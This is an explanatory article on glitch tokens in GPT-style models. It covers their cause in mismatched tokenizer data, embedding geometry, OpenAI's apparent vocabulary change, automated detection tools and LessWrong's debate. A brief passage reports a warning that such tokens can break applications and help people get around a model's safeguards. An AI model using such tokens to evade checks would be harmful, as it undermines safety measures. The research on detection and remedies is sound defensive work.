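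Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, counted 99 GPT-2 tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. This count is weaker evidence for a mismatch than it seems, because some tokens would be missing from any text. The vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, and 13 of those never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for web text. Leftovers can also have a count of zero even if the tokenizer and the model saw the same documents, because the longer tokens that contain them replace them everywhere. The published list has more than 99 glitch tokens, so some of those do occur in OpenWebText.

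A complete string such as "?????-?????-" is better evidence. It must have appeared often enough in the tokenizer's training data to be merged into a token, yet Lao Mein found no occurrences of it in OpenWebText. This isn't conclusive, because OpenWebText is a reconstruction of WebText and may lack some of the original pages.

The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), mentions no separate dataset for the tokenizer, which is true. The paper describes how OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's measure of approval. After removing duplicates and doing some cleaning, OpenAI had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The paper also gives the vocabulary size and the rule against merging different kinds of characters. But it doesn't say which text OpenAI used to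 choose the merges, so the omission doesn't show whether there was a separate dataset.

OpenAI has published the merge list, GPT-2's weights, a list of the most common websites in WebText and a sample of its documents. It has not published all of WebText or identified the text used to build the tokenizer. WebText is unlikely to have included r/counting, because the paper describes it as pages that Reddit linked to, not Reddit's own comments. OpenAI may have used a single dataset but built the tokenizer before removing duplicates and cleaning the text. The tokenizer would then have been built on all the repetitive logs and shop pages, while the model was trained on far fewer of them. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check this.

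Lao Mein doubts that OpenAI excluded most of the glitch tokens from the training data. GPT-2 treated the counters' usernames as the start of a Reddit post, which suggests it had learned something about them, although Lao Mein could not get it to count. One of the long "ÃÂ" tokens occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, always on archive.org, yet GPT-3 failed on every such string that Rumbelow and Watkins tried. Evidently, a token can be fairly common and still give a model little to learn from if it appears only in long repetitive runs on a few pages.

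### Reading a token the model has hardly seen

A model's input embeddings start as random numbers. Training adjusts a token's embedding only when that token appears in the input, because otherwise the embedding has no effect on the prediction. A token that never appears therefore stays near its starting value, apart from any general shrinking of the weights during training. When a user types that token, the model's layers receive a vector they were never trained to interpret.

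In Nanda's account of the failures in GPT-3, a model learns to repeat text from tokens that recur in its training data. Training never required it to copy a token that did not occur in that data, so its copying mechanism may not work on that token. This account also fits the three-shot tests, in which the models copied nonsense strings much more reliably than glitch tokens.

The random-start account does not fully fit GPT-J. The model's input and output tables are separate, so nothing should move the embedding of a token absent from the training data. Independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions point in unrelated directions, but GPT-J's odd tokens lie close together around the centroid, far from the origin, so their vectors are long and nearly identical. Something they share must have put them there. For example, if the training code added one adjustable offset to every embedding, that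 offset would move even the absent tokens.

### Writing it

On the output side, training affects every token all the time. Take one position in the training text where the correct next token is y. The model produces the vector h and gives each token t a probability p(t). With plain gradient descent and a step size of η, the unembedding vector of every token other than y changes by

Δu_t = −η p(t) h.

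This lowers the token's score on that h by η p(t)|h|². The correct token's vector moves in the opposite direction, by η(1 − p(y))h. A token that is never the correct answer never gets this increase, so the model learns to give it a very low probability in every context. Repeating the token on request requires the model to produce an output it has learned to make very unlikely.

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same vector for a token as input and output. If a token never appears in training, its vector gets no correction as an input but still gets all the downward pushes as an output. The vector is therefore its random starting value plus the effects of training the model not to write the token. Absent tokens also get nearly the same pushes, because the h vectors are the same for all of them, so their vectors tend to move together. This may be why so many of them ended up at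 almost the same distance from the centroid in the GPT-2 models. However, one reader found accented characters in GPT-2 whose embeddings were very small and so alike that they seemed untrained.

### The dot-product test

Another commenter proposed a more specific reason why GPT-2 might be unable to write some tokens. Suppose the model tries to write token i in the most direct way, by producing an h that equals u_i. It will choose a different token j if

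u_i·u_j > u_i·u_i.

Scherlis had made essentially this comparison in 2021. For example, let u_i = (1, 0) and u_j = (2, 1). With h = (1, 0), token i scores 1 and token j scores 2, so the model writes j.

The commenter thought that something like this explained the answer "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", and predicted, before checking, that the corresponding word for GPT-2 small would be "pioneer" or "pioneers". The prediction was only partly correct. The test also cannot confirm the explanation for "distribute", because OpenAI has not published the vectors of the models that gave that answer.

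A model can still write a token that fails the test. With h = (1, −3), token i scores 1 and token j scores −1, so i wins. Token i is ruled out completely only if other tokens surround it. A third token k with u_k = (0, −1) does this, because it puts u_i exactly halfway between u_j and u_k. For any h, the score of i is then the average of the other two scores, so it can never be higher than both. With h = (1, −3), k scores 3 and wins. The same holds in any number of dimensions for a token whose vector is a weighted average of others.

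*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* looked for such surrounded tokens by checking which tokens won for many random directions. It found 510 that never won, about 1% of the vocabulary, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 85 of the 133 tokens on the original list. In a control with 50,257 random embeddings, every one won at least 16 times, so the 510 failures were not due to chance. But random sampling can't prove that no winning direction exists, and the result leaves 48 of the listed tokens unexplained.

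Watkins objected that glitch tokens occur at all distances from the centroid. GPT2-xl is the hardest case for the geometric explanation because Rumbelow and Watkins had found many of its glitch tokens at the far edge. The token farthest from the centroid c cannot be surrounded by other tokens. If its vector is u, then h = u − c always gives it the highest score, since no other token extends as far in that direction. In GPT2-xl that token is "rawdownload", so the arrangement of the vectors does not prevent the model from writing it. To write it, the model would have to produce an h unlike those it learned to produce in training, which may be difficult but is not impossible. This fits GPT2-xl's better score in the three-shot tests.

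## Removing the tokens, detecting new ones, and judging the discovery

On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins updated it to note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, which now repeated the strings. The GPT-3 models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models directly, still failed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI does not seem to have explained the change publicly. Its *ChatGPT release notes* contain nothing about glitch tokens. In the entry for 13 February, the day before the note, the company announced that it had updated the free plan's model "in order to serve more users" and had made a faster version, previously called Turbo, the default for paying subscribers.

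OpenAI probably "patched" the faulty tokens by moving users to a model with a different vocabulary rather than by repairing the tokens themselves. In March, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* identified gpt-3.5-turbo as the model used in ChatGPT. According to Willison's *Understanding GPT tokenizers* (2023), that model and GPT-4 both use cl100k_base, a newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens that does not include " SolidGoldMagikarp". As Yedidia (2023) showed in *SmartyHeaderCode*, the new tokenizer splits the string into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", all of which are common enough for GPT-4 to handle easily.

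The dates fit this explanation. A model is trained with a fixed vocabulary, so OpenAI must have chosen cl100k_base before training a model on it. It could hardly have done both between 5 February and 9 February, when some paying users could already choose Turbo. OpenAI kept an older model available under the name "Legacy" until May, and one reader of Yedidia's post found that this model's token numbers went no higher than 50,280, which matches the older, smaller kind of vocabulary.

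The token " davidjl" is a better test, because it is a single token in both vocabularies. If OpenAI had repaired the published glitch tokens, it would presumably have repaired this one too. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both still failed on it that spring, and in June Goodside (2023) posted four conversations in which GPT-4 misread it. In one, GPT-4 counted four letters in "the username 'jdnl'". The titles ChatGPT generated for the conversations were also wrong and didn't match the misreadings inside them.

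The token number Willison gave, 23282, comes from the GPT-2 vocabulary, which Willison's lookup tool used. In cl100k_base, Yedidia found " davidjl" somewhere between 98,000 and 99,999, so OpenAI didn't just keep the old entry at its old position. The username may have entered the new vocabulary the same way it entered the old one, by appearing often in the text used to build it.

GPT-4 could still write the name. When Goodside split it into two or more pieces, the model joined them correctly. It had trouble only when the input contained the whole name, with its leading space, as one token.

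Rumbelow and Watkins had expected GPT-4 to keep the old vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A reader doubted this and pointed out that OpenAI had just published a new vocabulary, cl100k_base, in a software library. The reader thought OpenAI had changed the vocabulary for arithmetic, since cl100k_base has a token for each of the 1,110 strings of one to three digits.

There is no sign that OpenAI repaired the GPT-3 models, including davinci-instruct-beta, before it withdrew them in January 2024. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI gave computing capacity and a move to chat-style interfaces as its reasons.

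### New vocabulary, new glitch tokens

OpenAI published the list of tokens in cl100k_base but not their embeddings, so nobody outside the company could search the new models as Rumbelow and Watkins had searched GPT-2. Yedidia instead read through the last 2,000 or so tokens on the list, where long and rare strings are concentrated. For tokens made only of Roman letters and spaces, Yedidia mostly asked the models to repeat the token or spell it with hyphens.

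Only three tokens were impossible or very hard to repeat: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". GPT-4 mostly behaved as if they weren't in the prompt, while GPT-3.5 guessed. At temperature 0, gpt-3.5-turbo turned "SmartyHeaderCode" into "AndHashCode". Many more tokens, such as "edTextBox", were easy to repeat but hard to spell, because a model can learn to copy a token without learning which letters are in it.

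*A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens* (Fell, 2023) covered tokens 70,000 to 97,999. Fell gave ChatGPT lists of 200 tokens to repeat, each on its own line so that the tokenizer would not merge it with its neighbours, and used a script to find the ones missing from the reply. For each missing token, Fell asked ChatGPT twice more to repeat it, once to spell it and once to explain its meaning. Fell found 49 tokens that ChatGPT had difficulty repeating, about 0.2% of the range. The search left out pure punctuation and most word endings, and Fell expected many more glitch tokens at lower numbers.

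Fell put 11 of the 49 tokens in a separate group because ChatGPT seemed to interpret each one as a different word each time. The most extreme was " ForCanBeConverted", which produced ten different messages in ten runs at temperature 0. It is token number 80369, and the next two are " ForCanBeConvertedToF" and " ForCanBeConvertedToForeach". Fell wasn't sure why such triplets existed. They probably come from successive steps of the merging procedure, like " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan".

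Yedidia suspected that any sufficiently unlikely string might cause trouble, and that single tokens were only the easiest case. To test this, Yedidia had GPT-2 continue a text with the least likely token at each step. This often produced " petertodd". With the known glitch tokens excluded, it produced "Archdemoniferationarnaev mosqu conflicOrderableloads Asukaoppable". GPT-2 could not copy this string, though it easily copied a random string of letters that was many more tokens long.

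" conflic" looks like a leftover of "conflict", just as " practition" is a leftover of "practitioner", and GPT-2 omitted it when copying the string. This suggests that the string may have contained under-trained tokens that no one had listed. Yedidia found no comparable string for GPT-4, which repeated "blasphournemouth" and had slight trouble only when the context made "blasphemes" likely.

### Automatic detection

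These searches took a lot of work and covered less than a third of one vocabulary. Land and Bartolo, both at the AI company Cohere, automated the search for models with published weights. Their method has three steps.

Land and Bartolo first use only the tokenizer, converting each token to text and tokenizing that text again. If this gives a different result, no ordinary text can produce the original token, and they call it unreachable. They exclude these tokens, along with fragments of characters that can't be displayed, because neither can go into a test prompt.

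The second step ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they look. For models with separate input and output tables, the measure is the length of a token's input embedding. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. If a token never appears in the training input, only weight decay changes its embedding, which ends up close to zero.

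Models with tied embeddings need a different measure, because training pushes the vectors of absent tokens too, and all in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set R of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders, and average their output vectors:

u_ref = (1/|R|) Σ_{i∈R} u_i

They then compute how far every token t points away from that average:

d(t) = 1 − (u_t·u_ref) / (|u_t| |u_ref|)

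A token t is suspect if d(t) is small. If u_ref is (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) points in the same direction and has d = 0, while one at (4, −3) is at a right angle to u_ref and has d = 1. The method is not fully automatic for these models because someone has to choose R.

The third step tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens on the model itself, using repetitive prompts that make the model almost certain to repeat an ordinary token. Land and Bartolo count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in all of these prompts.

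They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose developers could supply the number of times each token occurred in training. The measures tracked those counts closely for both common and rare tokens. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 glitch tokens. Testing only the 993 top-ranked tokens confirmed 175 of these, or about 92%, with a fiftieth of the tests.

Land and Bartolo reported results for 24 models and found under-trained tokens in every one, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. A selection shows how much the figure varies:

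| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed, of those tested | Share of the whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built on the model's own training data | 10 of 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 | 0.35% |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma's | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma's | 3,161 of 5,117 | 1.2% |
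| Qwen1.5 32B | cl100k_base, extended | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.6% |

The GPT-NeoX and OLMo rows are good evidence for the mismatch explanation. Both models use essentially the same vocabulary, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the data used to build it. OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed tokens. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J differ in the same direction. Factors other than the vocabulary also matter, since the smaller Gemma model has four times as many confirmed tokens as the larger one.

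The figure for Qwen is probably too low, because 83% of the tested tokens fail and many of those just outside the top 2% would probably fail as well. The strict 1% threshold also excludes tokens that cause trouble only sometimes. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, which fits the doubts about whether GPT-2's training data lacked it.

A token can fail the test without being under-trained. Jamba, a model from AI21, gives its start-of-text marker a probability of about one in 100 million, even though the marker occurs throughout its training data. This is because the marker appeared only in the model's input, and the model was never trained to predict it.

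Without access to the weights, researchers have to rely on a model's answers. Land and Bartolo took strings that were under-trained in open models using cl100k_base and tried them on OpenAI's models. Every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. GPT-4o has a newer and larger vocabulary with its own glitch tokens, several of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, they looked for long tokens inside even longer ones. This gave them candidates such as "CandidateFaciNum", and they confirmed that some were faulty. None of the candidates caused errors in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer.

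*AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) automated this kind of search using only a model's public interface. It looks for tokens after which the model has little confidence in its one-token answer. On cl100k_base, it flagged 413 major and 65 minor anomalies at a cost of $24.39. Together they make up about 0.5% of the vocabulary, which is within Land and Bartolo's usual range, although that range counts tokens a model fails to repeat rather than tokens that leave it with low confidence.

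Three other tools from 2024 need access to the model's internals. GlitchHunter groups tokens by embedding and repeatedly narrows the groups that contain glitch tokens. GlitchProber learns to recognise glitch tokens from the model's internal activity on a sample of tokens, and can also adjust that activity to correct the output. GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model most uncertain about the next token.

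### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to build the tokenizer from the model's training text, which worked well for GPT-NeoX. Land and Bartolo also recommend cleaning text the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and using it. In GPT-2, for instance, users can type tab and carriage-return characters, but these appear untrained, which suggests that preprocessing removed or converted them.

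Matching the data isn't always enough, because a single file can create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, published the text used to train its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace some tokens to their origin. Several long tokens came from one document that repeated a run of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. A list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a word for eastern Swiss German. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can add to the count of a pair.

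Bad tokens are hard to remove afterwards. If OpenAI had deleted " SolidGoldMagikarp" from the GPT-2 vocabulary, the tokenizer would have produced " Solid" and "GoldMagikarp", the second of which is also a glitch token. Deleting a leftover fragment can also break a useful word. The tokenizer builds " practitioner" from " practition", so it would have to keep the fragment as an intermediate step and split it again whenever it remained after merging. According to *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, " practition" is still in the vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

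For a model already in use, a filter can look for known glitch tokens in the input. Deleting them would lose information, since " davidjl" is a real person's username. Splitting them into smaller tokens would keep that information, and Goodside's test with GPT-4 suggests the model can then handle the text. Filtering matters more when a model reads web pages or files that strangers have written. Land and Bartolo warn that glitch tokens can break applications and may help people get around a model's safeguards.

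A reader of Fell's post proposed varying how the tokenizer splits the same text. The training technique BPE-dropout does this by randomly skipping merges, which gives the model practice with fragments it would otherwise rarely see. Land and Bartolo mention it as a possible remedy but know of no direct comparison on leading models. Someone replied that varying the splits might work, but that very unlikely sequences of tokens could still cause failures. A commenter on the original post had suggested using a model's own probability estimates to reject such prompts, though that would also reject some unusual but legitimate text.

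Developers could also change how training treats rare tokens. Some apply weight decay to every embedding, some only to those in the current batch, and some to none. Land and Bartolo suspect this choice affects how well a model learns rare tokens, but found no systematic tests in recent large models. In May 2026, Fern released a technique for regularising training that came out of earlier work on what Fern called the "SolidGoldMagikarp stability problem".

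Checking a tokenizer takes comparatively little effort and has already led to repairs. Land and Bartolo found that Gemma's tokenizer split HTML tags before it could match them to their reserved tokens, and Google's team released a fix. But glitch tokens still appear in released models, as in the DeepSeek examples from January 2025.

### The argument over its importance

The original post has 683 points in LessWrong's index of glitch-token posts, against 192 for the next most popular. Its academic influence looks smaller. The research programme where Rumbelow and Watkins did the work lists 18 citations for it.

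Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, praised the post early on, though he said he had not checked it thoroughly. He was impressed that Rumbelow and Watkins had used technical tools to find an anomaly inside a model, matched it to strange outward behaviour, and then asked what it meant. He saw in this at least the beginnings of a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system will break instead of imagining how it will work, and wanted many more people to do the same.

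One commenter wondered whether researchers should keep such findings private until OpenAI declared a model trustworthy, since publishing them would let the company fix the problems before making that claim. Another replied that the models' capabilities were already public, so publishing ways to break them would do little harm. The fear of a quick patch was reasonable, since ChatGPT stopped failing within days. But the new vocabulary contained new glitch tokens, which researchers found within months.

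David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, didn't understand the fuss. He suspected uninteresting and perhaps well-understood effects, and passed on the colleague's argument about hubness. The colleague added that if hubness was the explanation, the same thing happens in many fields and isn't special to language models. Hubness turned out to explain only the odd neighbours in embedding space. Krueger's broader suspicion has held up better, because the cause, a mismatch between two sets of text, is mundane.

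Alex Altair, another LessWrong member, found the phenomenon interesting but thought it seemed to be just an oddity of tokenization. He asked why the post was the tenth-highest-rated in the site's history, even after adjusting for vote inflation, and why Yudkowsky seemed impressed. The reply was that Yudkowsky's point was less that this result was remarkable than that people should be doing this kind of work all the time. That explains Yudkowsky's reaction, but the vote total doesn't show how many readers agreed with him and how many just enjoyed the strange answers.

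A later reviewer on LessWrong accepted that the mechanism was now understood but still drew a lesson from it about how models behave outside the conditions they were trained for. A model assigns more or less random features to a token it has hardly seen, so a prompt with that token takes the model outside those conditions. The reviewer believed that newer models were mostly or entirely free of the problem, which was true of most of the original strings but not of glitch tokens in general. The lesson has a limit, since the models in the three-shot tests had little trouble with nonsense strings made of familiar tokens.
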